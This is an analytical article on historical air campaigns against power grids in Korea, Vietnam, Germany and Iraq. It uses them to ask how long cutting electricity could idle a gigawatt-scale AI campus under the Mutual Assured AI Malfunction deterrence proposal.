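# Air campaigns against electric grids and what they show about idling gigawatt-scale AI campuses

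## Power grids and the proposal to stop AI projects by cutting their electricity

An air campaign against an electric grid is a series of attacks by aircraft, missiles or drones on a country's power stations, high-voltage lines and substations. American air planners took up the idea in the 1930s, and since 1950 attackers have struck the power systems of North Korea, North Vietnam, Iraq, Serbia, Ukraine and, in 2026, Iran and the Gulf states. *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (Griffith, 1994) sorts the attackers' aims into four: to break civilian morale, to punish political leaders for their policy, to hamper the armed forces, and to slow war production. Griffith, a US Air Force officer, judged that the record supported attacking grids only for the last aim, and only in a long war of attrition against a country that gets no outside help.

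Some strategists now suggest that a state that feared a rival's AI project might also use attacks on the power grid to stop it, without striking the AI campus itself. The most capable AI models are produced at these campuses, which are groups of data centres on one site that draw hundreds of megawatts (MW) or more. The largest projects run to a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Whether cutting the electricity would work depends less on AI than on how power systems fail and recover, and past air campaigns provide considerable evidence on both.

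### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of the idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that the only state with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might build weapons that no other state could counter, or might lose control of the AI. Either outcome would put rivals in mortal danger, so they would disable the project before it was finished. Because every state can foresee this, each has a reason to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

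The threat deters only if sabotage is practical. Hendrycks and colleagues think it is, and write of the "relative ease of sabotaging a destabilizing AI project". They say little about electricity. They name "nearby power plants", along with the systems that cool the chips, as possible targets of an open cyberattack, and suggest that states improve their ability to disrupt a project's cooling or power by hacking. Their escalation ladder, which ranks measures from mild to severe, includes cyberattacks on data centres "or corresponding power plants" and, one rung higher, physical strikes on them. They add that physical strikes on data centres are "likely unnecessary". So they list bombing a power station as a possibility but do not recommend it, and their section on deterrence does not estimate how long a campus would stay idle after losing power.

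Hendrycks and Khoja's later defence, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), does not fill that gap. It replies to critics who doubt, among other things, that sabotage would do enough damage to deter a determined state. The essay argues that AI development is vulnerable because the hardware costs billions, the buildings are too large and too hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. It mentions the power grid only as an example of successful deterrence, since no cyberattack has taken down the American one. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off destabilising projects "for some years", until states can agree on something more stable. A power cut would have to last a long time, or recur often, to contribute much to that.

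### How a grid works

Generators produce electricity at a fairly low voltage, 10,000 to 25,000 volts in North America. A transformer beside the plant raises it to 230,000 volts or more, because high voltage loses less energy as heat over long distances. The transmission grid, a network of high-voltage lines, then carries the power from plants to regions. Substations connect the lines, and their transformers and switches change the voltage and route the power. Near a town, more transformers lower the voltage again, and the distribution network, the local wires on poles or under streets, delivers electricity to homes and shops. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry into a 2003 failure that hit about 50 million people, describes this structure. Besides generation, transmission and distribution, Griffith includes control, the staff and equipment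 that watch and adjust the system.

Power on such a network spreads over every connected path at once, most of it taking the easiest, and operators have no cheap way to send it down a chosen line. This matters for the ladder of attacks described above, because a campus that buys from the public grid has no "corresponding" power plant. It draws on all the grid's plants together, and if one stops, the others can make up the difference as long as they have output to spare. The phrase suits a campus with its own on-site power plant, or one in a region with few plants and weak links to its neighbours.

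Power plants must produce electricity at the moment customers use it because large amounts are expensive to store, though batteries can now help for minutes or hours. The generators on a grid all spin in step, producing current at 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers use more power than the plants supply, the extra energy comes from the spinning machines, which slow down and lower the frequency across the whole system. Low frequency can damage turbines, so plants disconnect to protect them, which leaves less supply for the same demand.

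Operators break this spiral by load shedding, which means cutting off some users so that demand does not exceed supply. Relays do it automatically when the frequency falls too far, and operators can also order it from the control room. Texas came close to a collapse of its whole grid in February 2021, when a freeze disabled power plants across the state. According to S&P Global (2021), the frequency stayed below 59.4 cycles a second for four minutes and 23 seconds, and nine minutes at that level would have knocked out more generation. The state's grid operator had begun cutting off customers earlier that night to prevent a collapse.

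Faults can spread through the lines as well. When one line fails, its power shifts instantly to the others. They heat up and sag, and a wire that sags into a tree short-circuits and drops out too. Operators guard against this by running the system so that it could survive the loss of its single most important line or generator, a rule called N-1. After any such loss, American rules give them 30 minutes to get back to a state where they could survive another. N-1 suits random breakdowns, which rarely come several at a time, but it doesn't guarantee that the grid will survive many failures at once, which is what an air attack tries to cause.

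The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 showed how fast a grid can collapse even without an attack. Voltage rose in southern and western Spain, and generators began switching off to protect themselves. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, lists losses of 355 MW, then 727 MW 19 seconds later, then 928 MW a second after that. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not help, because the problem was excess voltage. The whole peninsula lost power within half a minute of the first generator loss.

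During a cascade, a grid may break into islands, regions that have lost their links to the rest of the grid and must balance supply and demand on their own. An island with enough power plants for its customers can keep running while the areas around it are blacked out, but one with too few must quickly disconnect some customers or lose power too.

Operators also use islands to restart a grid after a total blackout. Most power stations need electricity to start, for their pumps, fans and controls, so operators begin with the few that can start unaided, a procedure called a black start. The *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27* from NESO, Great Britain's power system operator, sets out the sequence. Self-starting plants energise a nearby stretch of network. Operators connect customers to it in blocks, about ten minutes apart, because a block that is too large would lower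 the frequency and shut the plant down again. Other stations then join, and the islands grow and merge. Under the plan, operators should connect the first block of customers within two and a half hours.

Help from neighbouring grids greatly speeds up restoration. In Spain, operators re-energised a line from France 11 minutes after the collapse, according to ENTSO-E's preliminary timeline (2025). Portugal's two self-starting plants succeeded only after failed attempts, and neither did so until more than three and a half hours into the blackout. Even so, operators fully restored Portugal's transmission grid in just under 12 hours and Spain's in about 15 and a half.

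### Sharing out a shortage

Spain and Portugal still had their power stations the morning after the blackout. Suppose instead that a country has steady demand of 10 GW and plants that can supply exactly that, and then loses 4 GW of those plants. The remaining 6 GW cannot serve everyone at once, so the operator must decide who goes without power, and when.

If everybody took an equal share of the loss, each customer would be off for 40 percent of the time, or 9.6 hours a day. No government would do that, because hospitals and waterworks would go dark with the rest. It would name priority users, consumers that the authorities keep supplied when they cut others off. Say these draw 2 GW. The other customers want 8 GW and must share 4 GW, so each is off half the time, 12 hours a day. In general, with total demand *D*, protected demand *P* and a shortfall *S*,

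hours off per day = 24 × *S* / (*D* − *P*).

Under this formula, everyone else gets less power as the protected list grows. If priority users in this country drew 6 GW, there would be none left for anyone else.

The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code* (2026) sets out how Britain would do this. Each local network divides its unprotected customers into 18 blocks of roughly equal demand and switches them off in turn, nominally for three hours at a time. In the invented country each block would draw about 0.44 GW, so nine blocks would be off at any moment and nine on. British planners treat that even split as the worst case for switching, and allow up to an hour for each changeover. The arithmetic above leaves out the reserve that a prudent operator keeps for the next failure. Holding back 0.5 GW would raise the cuts to 13.5 hours a day. The arithmetic also leaves out the fall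 in demand at night. If demand dropped to 7 GW for eight hours, the daily total with no reserve would fall from 12 hours to 9.6.

Suppose an AI campus accounts for 1 GW of the unprotected demand. It draws more power than two whole blocks, so the operator can hardly overlook it, and the government's decision on how to classify it affects everyone else.

| Treatment of the 1 GW campus | Campus runs | Other unprotected customers are off |
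|---|---|---|
| On the protected list | 24 hours a day | 13.7 hours a day |
| Rationed like everyone else | 12 hours a day | 12 hours a day |
| Cut off completely | not at all | 10.3 hours a day |

A country that had lost two-fifths of its power could therefore still run the campus around the clock, but other customers would get 3.4 fewer hours of electricity a day than if the campus were shut down. Whether to impose that is a political decision, and the British list of protected sites gives some idea of how a government sets such priorities in peacetime. The list covers energy infrastructure, major hospitals, emergency control rooms, water and other essential services, along with some heavy industry that repeated cuts would damage. Data centres qualify if they are "vital to the operation of Essential Services", and most applicants must also show that standby generators would not be enough.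 A campus that only trained models would struggle to qualify under that wording. But the same tier covers sites on which national security depends, and a government that saw its AI project as a matter of national security could easily include it.

Texas in 2021 is the nearest real parallel. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, the body that sets North American reliability standards, reports an average loss of 34,000 MW of generation for more than two days, nearly half the state's record winter demand. The power cuts did not rotate among customers as they are supposed to. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021).

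### Blackout or shortage, plant or network

The Iberian collapse was a blackout, while the invented country has a capacity shortage. A blackout is sudden and total, but if the equipment is sound, operators can restart the grid within hours or days. In a capacity shortage, the plants still running, or the lines from them, cannot meet demand. The authorities then ration electricity, possibly for months, until repairs, new equipment or imports restore enough supply. British rules treat the two differently. NESO handles sudden shortfalls, and the emergency code applies to prolonged ones or to long-term damage to the system. A blackout can also lead to a shortage. After the 2003 blackout, power returned to every affected part of the United States within four days, but parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week before full supply returned.

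An attack on a power grid can cause a blackout or a shortage. A blackout is more dramatic but much shorter. During a shortage the grid still has some power, and the government under attack decides where to send it, which can include the large consumer that the attacker is trying to stop.

The effect of an attack also depends on which part of the grid it damages. Griffith notes that a country can restore lost generation only by repairing the plant or importing power from another. The shortfall is national because all the plants feed one pool. Damage to the transmission grid has a more local effect. Plants may be able to run but unable to send out their power, so one region has a surplus while another goes short. Operators can often route power around a broken line or substation, within the limits of the remaining lines. Where they cannot, recovery may have to wait for large power transformers,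 which are custom-built and can take months or years to replace. Damage to local distribution wires cuts power to streets and districts but not to the rest of the country.

The number of power stations destroyed does not show how much electricity a given campus receives. A campus may run normally during a severe national shortage if it is beside a working plant, or lose power when the country has plenty of electricity if the line supplying it is broken.

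### Idling and how to measure it

Idling a facility leaves its equipment intact but without the power to run, while destroying it forces the owner to rebuild. The difference is large for an AI campus. An idled campus's chips and buildings are ready to work again when the power returns, and a training run can resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, so the owner mainly loses time. The length of the delay depends not only on the attacker but also on how fast the other side repairs its grid and whom it supplies in the meantime, and an attacker who wants the effect to last has to keep attacking.

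Idling a campus by attacking a public grid also harms many people who have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would spare them, but distance doesn't protect city residents if the attacker strikes a grid they share with the campus. The aim does resemble the one Griffith thought defensible, which was to slow production. However, he thought it defensible only in a prolonged war against a country without outside support, whereas under MAIM, sabotage is meant to avoid war.

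Four measures make it possible to set one campaign beside another and ask what each would have done to a campus.

The share of power lost is best measured against available capacity, the power that plants could actually deliver before the attack, which is often well below their nameplate capacity. Losing 4 GW out of an available 10 GW is a loss of 40 percent, but it would look like 29 percent against a nameplate total of 14 GW. Reports use the two bases interchangeably, and some use peak demand instead. Even for the well-documented peacetime outages in Texas, "almost half" refers both to the 52.3 GW out of action at the worst moment, as a share of the state's generating capacity (S&P Global), and to the 34 GW average outage, as a share of record demand (FERC and NERC).

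**Time to first supply** is the interval between the loss of power and the return of any of it. It shows how quickly the authorities could restore power to a few favoured users.

**Time to full capacity** runs from the loss until the system can again meet all demand, and it is usually much longer. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard* shows a similar gap even for a grid that has not been bombed. By the end of December 2026, Britain must be able to restore 60 percent of demand in every region within 24 hours of a total blackout, and all of it within five days.

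National averages can be badly misleading about how an air campaign would affect an AI campus. Griffith found that political leaders and armed forces had generally prepared for the loss of the national grid and carried on without it, while civilians suffered the deaths and disease. A campus that its government grouped with the leaders and armed forces might lose very little, even if most of the country lost power.

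## North Korea 1952 and North Vietnam 1967 to 1972

Griffith's doubts about attacking grids come mostly from two wars in which American aircraft destroyed nearly all of a country's generating capacity and its government kept fighting. Both grids were tiny by modern standards, so the percentages of capacity destroyed apply less well today than the ways people coped.

### Korea

A few hydroelectric complexes made about 90 percent of North Korea's electricity. The largest, Suiho, stood on the Yalu River at the Chinese border and also supplied factories across the river in Manchuria. American bombers hit one complex in September 1950, but commanders soon stopped these attacks, partly for fear of provoking China. China entered the war anyway, the front stalled, and truce talks began in July 1951.

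The United States then tried to cut the roads and railways that fed the front. According to Griffith, this stopped 95 percent of supplies, but the remaining 5 percent was enough for the communist armies to build up stocks. Air planners turned to attacking the electricity supply, chiefly to make the war more damaging for the communist leaders until they agreed to a truce. They also hoped to slow production. Earlier bombing had driven North Korean industry into small workshops and tunnels, which were hard to hit one by one but still needed power.

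The attacks on North Korea's power plants began on 23 June 1952 and lasted four days. They disabled 11 of the 13 generating facilities and cut the country's power by about 90 percent. The CIA's *The Yalu Bombings* (1952) reported that North Korea was left with one insignificant hydroelectric plant and several small thermal plants that ran independently.

Accounts differ on how long the blackout lasted. The US Army's official history, reproduced in Korean War Online's *The Air and Sea War, Mid-1952*, gives two weeks without power and then a gradual recovery. The blackout seems to have lasted longer in the capital. The Polish Embassy in North Korea's *Report from the Embassy of the People's Republic of Poland* (1952) dates the return of electricity to around 20 July, four weeks after the first raid, and a North Korean military message in a CIA (1952) bulletin of 3 July had forecast the same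 date. The Polish diplomats wrote that until then industry had stopped almost completely and cities had no water. The authorities restored power first to industry, then to the waterworks, and then to lighting for people who worked underground and for the embassies. In August the supply was still limited and kept failing.

Soviet and Chinese technicians arrived quickly to make repairs. According to a second CIA (1952) bulletin, Suiho may have been back at its old output by 23 August, two months after the attack, because the bombs had not damaged its generators. Three weeks later American bombers knocked it out again. A U.S. Air Force chronology records that almost no hydroelectric plant in the country was working in November, yet by mid-January 1953 two of Suiho's four generators were running. Pilots hit other plants whenever the plants seemed to be recovering. One round of attacks therefore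 caused two to four weeks of blackout and perhaps two months of reduced output at the biggest plant, and longer disruption required repeated bombing.

The clearest effect on heavy industry was across the border in Manchuria. Griffith, drawing on Air Force histories, puts the region's loss at 23 percent of its power requirements for 1952. Thirty of its 51 important industries missed their production quotas that year, and four fell as much as 75 percent short. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Manchuria was short of power before the raids and an industry can miss a quota while still growing. The CIA's *The Electric Power Industry in Manchuria* (1953) estimated that the region generated 45 percent more electricity in 1952 than in 1951. Suiho could send Manchuria about 200 MW, compared with a total installed capacity of a little over 1,000 MW, and the authorities rationed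 all but the most essential consumers.

The attacks did not bring a truce, and the war went on for more than a year afterward. Washington had not consulted the British government, which narrowly survived a vote of censure over the bombing.

### North Vietnam

Rolling Thunder, the American air campaign against North Vietnam, began in March 1965 but did not hit the power system heavily until the spring of 1967, after attacks on supply routes and oil had achieved less than hoped. President Johnson approved strikes on the power stations in stages, leaving Hanoi's until last. By the end of May, American aircraft had hit 14 of 22 power targets and destroyed 85 percent of the country's generating capacity.

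The government asked households to use less electricity and embassies in Hanoi to turn off their air conditioners. It powered priority users with about 2,000 portable generators and five underground diesel stations. Griffith found no sign that the port of Haiphong unloaded ships more slowly. The CIA concluded that industry had suffered but that the North could fight on as before. In May, McGeorge Bundy, who had been Johnson's national security adviser until the year before, told the president that the lights had "not stayed off in Haiphong" and that the war effort did not depend on them anyway.

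Rolling Thunder ended in October 1968, and the North had three and a half years to recover. By 1972 it had a new hydroelectric plant at Lang Chi, its largest yet, which supplied three-quarters of the power its industry used. American aircraft returned that April in a campaign called Linebacker I, hit Lang Chi in June, and by October had eliminated 70 percent of national capacity. Linebacker II, an 11-day campaign in December, cut what was left from 115 MW to 29 MW.

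That last step was a 75 percent drop. Griffith's "almost 90 percent" covers both campaigns, which implies that the whole country had less than 300 MW before the spring. One Hanoi power station stayed out of action for six months. According to the Air Force's own survey, the remaining electricity probably went to the more important factories, foreign embassies and selected government buildings. North Vietnam signed a peace agreement in January 1973, but Griffith thought it was unclear how much the power loss had contributed.

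### How they managed without the grid

Both governments began by getting more use out of the electricity they still had. North Korea staggered working hours. Three workshops that each need 1 MW for an eight-hour shift would together need 3 MW if they all worked in the daytime. If they work one after another, a steady 1 MW is enough for all three to run full shifts.

Small generators replaced the grid where it could not deliver even that. North Koreans bought them for mines and factories, and North Vietnam distributed its 2,000 generators among the users it most wanted to protect. A ministry or a radio station needs so little power that a trailer-mounted generator can supply it. Some American planners expected the generators' fuel needs to strain North Vietnam's supply lines, but an Air Force study found no concrete evidence that they did.

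Other work went on without electricity. North Vietnamese factories dispersed and went back to hand tools, and some built small stations where flowing water drove the machinery directly.

The last substitute was to import goods instead of making them. By 1968 the Soviet Union and China were sending North Vietnam $600 million in economic aid and $1 billion in military aid. North Korea had obtained most of its war material from the same two countries, so the loss of 90 percent of its grid had little effect at the front.

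### Why attack power at all?

Griffith tested each of the four aims that attackers have had against this record.

The hope of breaking morale goes back to the Air Corps Tactical School, the US Army's school for airmen in the 1930s. Its instructors used New York as their example and expected that people without trains, lifts or a reliable water supply would accept peace terms. Studies after the Second World War found that bombing did lower morale, largely because people lost electricity, but it left them apathetic and they rarely turned on their governments. Griffith adds that Americans overrate attacks on electricity because they use so much of it themselves, whereas many Vietnamese were used to candles and oil lamps.

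In both wars, the main purpose of the attacks was to make it harder for leaders to keep fighting. This failed, he argues, because governments fight over things they value far more than power stations, and because a leader who backs down may lose office. The leaders also still had electricity themselves.

Bombing a grid does little direct military harm for a similar reason. Armed forces use little electricity (about 1 percent of the American total when Griffith wrote), they get priority in any rationing, and field units carry generators. Griffith made the same argument about Iraq in 1991.

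Production is different because many industrial processes cannot run without electricity. In wartime Germany and Japan, industry used 92 percent of the electricity. But lost output changes a war only if the army runs out of supplies, so the war must last long enough to exhaust stockpiles, and the country must be unable to import replacements. Griffith also thought the power system had to be concentrated, with few interconnections, for an attacker to cut off the electricity. North Korea and North Vietnam had concentrated systems but could import almost everything.

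Griffith's argument is persuasive about the two wars, with two reservations. American aircraft were bombing many other targets at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the power loss. Griffith also judges the attacks by whether they helped to win the war or change a government's policy. An attacker who only wants to delay one industrial project needs to achieve much less, and by that standard the stoppage of North Korean industry in the summer of 1952 was a success, though a short one.

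### The German power stations nobody attacked

Griffith based his one favourable verdict on the US Strategic Bombing Survey, the official American inquiry into the bombing of Germany and Japan, because he had no bombing campaign to cite. The Allies never attacked the German power system systematically. Their analysts believed that it could move electricity freely between regions and had 15 to 20 percent spare capacity, and one influential committee ranked it thirteenth among possible targets.

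After the war the Survey's investigators found nearly the reverse. German output was concentrated in a few plants, there was very little reserve, and operators could shift only limited amounts of power. The Survey concluded that if the Allies had made power stations and substations a priority as soon as they were in range, the destruction would have had "serious effects on Germany's war production". It reached the opposite conclusion about Japan, where most electricity came from many small hydroelectric plants.

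In November 1943 the German authorities cut electricity supply by the equivalent of 8 percent of peak demand. Production of synthetic nitrogen, which is used in explosives and fertiliser, fell by 12.5 percent, and steel production fell by 20 percent.

Griffith accepted that a concentrated attack would have strained German industry severely but doubted that it would clearly have brought victory sooner. Stocks of steel and nitrogen could have covered a gap. Most German factories worked a single shift, so they could have staggered work, as North Korea later did. Industrial firms, such as aluminium producers and the Krupp ironworks, owned and ran 42 percent of the country's generating capacity. Destroying half of the public system would therefore have removed only about 29 percent of total capacity.

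### A factory that cannot do without power

Griffith was thinking about whole war economies, in which a state can find other ways to do thousands of small jobs. An AI campus is roughly like a single factory that needs 1 GW day and night and produces nothing without it, so most of those substitutes are unavailable to it.

A gigawatt-scale AI campus has no idle night shift to move work into, and it can't go back to hand tools. Griffith mentions military emergency generators of up to 1.5 MW, and the campus would need about 670 of them running continuously. Imports can replace lost steel or shells, which many countries make, but not a product whose value lies in having it before anyone else. The argument that cutting power cuts production is therefore stronger for the campus than it was for North Vietnam's workshops. The German figures also support this argument, because steel output fell by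 a larger percentage than the power supply did, even though steel was vital to the war.

An AI campus could still keep running if it had its own generators or if the government gave it priority for the remaining power. German aluminium plants had generators on site, and Griffith thought attackers could hardly have hit those generators without destroying the plants too, which goes beyond idling them. North Korea restored power to industry before it restored water to its cities, so a state under attack may well put a prized factory ahead of its citizens.

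Giving a factory priority only helps if the country still has enough power to run it. A country that could generate 50 GW and lost 90 percent of it would have 5 GW left, enough to run a 1 GW factory and leave 4 GW for everyone else. A country that started with 5 GW would have 0.5 GW left after the same loss, and the factory would stop whatever its priority.

### What the size of these grids limits

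The 29 MW that North Vietnam had left at the end of 1972 would run about 3 percent of a gigawatt campus. Running all year, such a campus would use 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, more than twice what Manchuria generated in 1952. Wartime Germany generated 86 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of just under 10 GW, but the Allies never mounted a campaign against its grid. The only large modern grid in Griffith's study that American aircraft attacked was Iraq's in 1991, which had 9.5 GW of capacity.

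American aircraft could knock out 85 or 90 percent of these systems mainly because there were so few targets, with 13 generating facilities in North Korea and 22 power targets of all kinds in North Vietnam. Large countries spread their generation much more widely. Griffith cites a 1992 estimate that China's 100 biggest plants held only a quarter of its capacity. Knocking out 90 percent of a grid like that would take a far bigger campaign than either of these, and plants still running could help replace the lost output in the meantime.

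The small size of both power systems also makes the defenders look more resilient than they were. Two thousand portable generators could keep North Vietnam's priority users going because those users needed so little power. Neither country had a customer that drew a gigawatt, so neither government had to choose between supplying one and supplying everybody else.

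## Iraq 1991: the bombing of the power stations

When the United States and its allies went to war in January 1991 to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, they attacked a power system more than 30 times the size of North Vietnam's. Iraq's 19 large stations had a combined nameplate capacity of about 9,500 MW. Demand reached a record 5,162 MW in 1990, so almost half of the capacity was in reserve. A 400,000-volt network ran the length of the country and could move large amounts of power between regions.

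These figures come from the International Study Team's *Health and Welfare in Iraq After the Gulf Crisis* (1991). UNICEF and several charities paid 87 researchers to tour Iraq without Iraqi supervision in late August and early September, six months after the war. They inspected 16 of the 19 stations and asked the staff what had happened at each. Most later accounts rely on their work, including the US Air Force's official study of the campaign, the Gulf War Air Power Survey's *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993).

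The bombing lasted 43 days, from 17 January to 28 February. Griffith puts the attacks on electricity at 215 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft), about 1 percent of the American total. The Air Power Survey counts 18 power stations and nine substations among the targets, and 11 of the stations came under attack in the first two days. Some of the first strikes used conductive filaments to short-circuit equipment, a method NATO also used over Serbia in 1999.

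According to Griffith, the campaign cut generating capacity to less than 300 MW and the grid's ability to transmit power to about a quarter of its pre-war level. The Gulf War Air Power Survey gives a smaller loss, 88 percent of installed capacity. The remaining 12 percent, or about 1,100 MW, was in smaller plants that the coalition did not attack, but because of damage to substations, these could probably serve only their own neighbourhoods. Griffith's figure therefore seems to measure the power the grid could still deliver, while the Survey's measures the capacity that still existed.

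### A blackout meant to be reversible

President George H. W. Bush wanted to limit long-term damage to the Iraqi economy. The planners' guidance was therefore to disable the equipment that connects power stations to the network and spare the generating machinery, so that Iraq could recover quickly after the war.

During the war, the planners wanted the whole country to lose power at once. The government, the army and the air defences would have to switch to backup generators, and the planners hoped the switch would disrupt computers and telephone exchanges. They also believed that chemical and biological weapons plants used a lot of electricity, and some thought that darkness in Baghdad would loosen Saddam Hussein's hold on the country. Because backup generators burn fuel, the planners also targeted oil refineries. The bombing disabled more than 90 percent of refining capacity, but the Iraqi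 army had large stocks of fuel and the ground war lasted only 100 hours, so the army never ran seriously short.

A power station usually takes much longer to repair when bombs hit its generating hall than when they hit its switchyard, the outdoor area where transformers and switches connect the station to the lines. Crews can replace a switchyard's many parts one at a time, borrow from other yards, or wire around a broken section and accept a less reliable connection. A generating hall contains a few very large machines, and crews cannot wire around a wrecked turbine. The boilers, pumps, pipes and controls must all work too, and repairs usually need parts and specialists from the original manufacturer. *Allied Air War Struck Broadly in Iraq* (Barton Gellman, Washington Post, 1991) reported American estimates of about a year to repair a switchyard, with Western help, and five years for a generating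 hall.

In practice, the bombs damaged boilers and generating halls about as often as transformers and switchyards. The Air Power Survey gives several reasons. The memo explaining the restriction did not reach all the combat units until early February. Targeting officers had learned to prefer large buildings, a habit from the days of unguided bombs. Commanders also could not tell whether a station was out of action and feared that the Iraqis would restart it before the war ended, so they sent aircraft back. They attacked one station near Basra 13 times, the last time 15 minutes before the ceasefire. The Survey concedes that the attackers probably did more damage than they needed to, and intelligence analysts suggested after the war that losing far fewer large stations at once would have brought down the whole grid.

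The planners who spoke to Gellman in June 1991 described a harsher aim. Colonel John Warden, an Air Force strategist whose staff had drafted the first plan for the air campaign, said that Saddam Hussein could not restore the electricity without foreign help and that this gave the allies "long-term leverage". Another officer said that the attacks on infrastructure were meant to speed up the effect of the United Nations trade sanctions, in force since August 1990. These statements are hard to reconcile with the official aim of a quick recovery. They may reflect disagreement among the planners, or officers may have come up with the justification afterwards. Warden overestimated how much Iraq would depend on foreign help.

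### How the grid went down

Iraqi engineers caused some of the blackout themselves by shutting stations down, both to protect the equipment from disturbances on the failing network and in the hope that the bombers would leave idle plants alone. The manager of one 840 MW station in the south disconnected it on 19 January, while it could still run. According to Gellman, the Iraqis switched off what was left of the national grid between the sixth and seventh days of the war.

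American officers took several days to learn how much of the grid was off. On the second day, intelligence analysts worried that it might be coming back, and one of the leading planners seems not to have been convinced until 23 January that at least half of the system in central and southern Iraq was off. Satellites had photographed no power station in the centre or north before 21 January. In northern Iraq, where the attacking aircraft had no precision weapons, the lights went out more gradually, and pilots still saw lit towns. One 240 MW station near Kirkuk kept running at reduced output until 18 February.

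An area could lose power even if most of its own equipment was undamaged. Attackers hit few electrical facilities in the northern province of Erbil and none of its main substations, but the province had no electricity from 17 January to 16 April, when a station near Kirkuk began supplying it again.

Other stations recovered during the war and were attacked again. A small hydroelectric plant north of Baghdad restarted in late January, and aircraft bombed it on 7 February. The national blackout therefore lasted as long as the bombing, and recovery could not properly begin until the ceasefire on 28 February.

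### Repair under sanctions

Iraq made none of the specialised parts its power stations needed. European, Japanese and American companies had built the stations, and sanctions kept spare parts out. A turbine rotor from one large station near Baghdad was still in England, where it had gone for repair before the war.

Engineers took apart the worst-damaged machines to mend the least damaged. At the station near Kirkuk that had run until 18 February, crews began repairs the next day. They had the first of its 12 generators running again on 3 March and the tenth on 13 April, using parts from other wrecked stations for some of them. Technicians rebuilt one power line into a southern substation with pieces of the line next to it. Where a switching station was beyond repair, they bypassed it by joining the lines at the pylons. At Bayji, the largest fuel-burning station, 500 engineers and technicians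 had four of six units running by 18 April, according to the Iraqi authorities.

Iraq had a large reserve of generating capacity before the war, so it could strip a good share of its generators for parts and still aim to meet its old peak demand. The table therefore compares the recovery with both installed capacity and peak demand.

| Date in 1991 | Share of installed capacity (9,500 MW) | Approximate output | Share of 1990 peak demand |
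|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the ceasefire | 3–4% | 300–400 MW | 6–7% |
| Late April to early May | 23% | 2,200 MW | 42% |
| June | 20–25% | 1,900–2,400 MW | 37–46% |
| Late August to early September | 37% | 3,500 MW | 68% |

The first two rows come from a Harvard University team cited in Human Rights Watch's *Objects Attacked*, the third from Gellman, and the last from the International Study Team. The Harvard figures are shares of the "pre-war level", which is taken here to mean installed capacity because the first figure then matches Griffith's 300 MW. If it meant output, the real amounts would be lower. The June figure is no higher than May's, and Iraq's industry minister blamed the slow progress on a lack of spare parts.

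The table also does not show the large differences between places. In May most big cities had electricity for 18 to 20 hours a day, but one hospital in the southern city of Najaf ran its generator for two hours in the morning and one in the evening because it was short of kerosene. In September the two main stations around Basra could produce 45 MW of their original 1,000 MW. Mosul, in the north, was receiving 120 to 220 MW, compared with a pre-war peak of 320 MW, and operators cut off some districts every day. Damage to the switching stations also kept Iraq from using all the generating capacity it had repaired.

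A 1 GW AI campus in Iraq would have been idle throughout the war and for some weeks afterward, even with top priority, because the entire grid could not have supplied it. By early May the country was probably generating about 2,200 MW. If the lines to the campus were working, a government that put it first could then have run it, leaving 1,200 MW for 18 million people. The stoppage would have lasted roughly three months, nearly half of it under continuous bombing.

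### Forecasts and what happened

On 27 February 1991, the day before the ceasefire, the Iraqi engineer Thakir Ismail Qubaisi said that Baghdad would need at least a year to restore its full power supply. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Baghdad May Not Have Full Power for a Year*, he also said that the raids had destroyed all ten of the city's substations, but nobody had confirmed this.

American analysts at first expected repairs to Baghdad's main power station to take two years. According to the Air Power Survey, the station was working at 90 percent of its pre-war capacity by mid-1992, and the city had no power cuts during a very hot summer even though almost everyone with an air conditioner was using it. The Survey took this from a single newspaper report. If that report is right, Baghdad's recovery took about 16 months from the ceasefire, and Qubaisi's forecast was good.

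The published Survey dates the recovery of Baghdad's electricity to the summer of 1992. Griffith, citing the Survey, wrote that Iraq had restored its electricity by the summer of 1991, but he wrote his thesis in the 1992–93 academic year, before the Survey came out, and seems to have got the year wrong. The Study Team's visit supports the later date. The team found that in September 1991 the country could still meet only two-thirds of its prewar peak demand.

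The Study Team and the Survey also differed in scope. The team surveyed the whole country, while the Survey's evidence concerns Baghdad, which the government gave priority in reconstruction. Lower demand accounted for part of the recovery. According to a Washington Institute analysis from the sanctions years, Iraq had restored enough power for its needs at the time, but it needed far less than before the war, chiefly because of the state of its heavy industry.

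The Study Team's engineers thought that Iraq had used up its salvageable parts, that its hasty repairs would soon break down and that electricity output would fall. This forecast was too pessimistic, at least for Baghdad; the Survey's pages on Baghdad do not show how the rest of the country fared. The engineers were right that the repairs fell short of normal standards, but American planners and foreign engineers had both underestimated what Iraqi technicians could do with salvaged parts.

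### Who kept power

Griffith, a weapons officer on an F-15E that the Iraqis shot down on 19 January, spent six weeks as a prisoner, mainly in Baghdad. Most of the places where his captors held him had no electricity, but two did. One was the underground headquarters of military intelligence, where guards took him for interrogation several times over two weeks. It had light, heating, ventilation and a working kitchen, and the power never failed while he was there. The other was a regional headquarters of the Iraqi Intelligence Service, where he took a lift down to his cell. Guards started a generator outside that building when they needed it.

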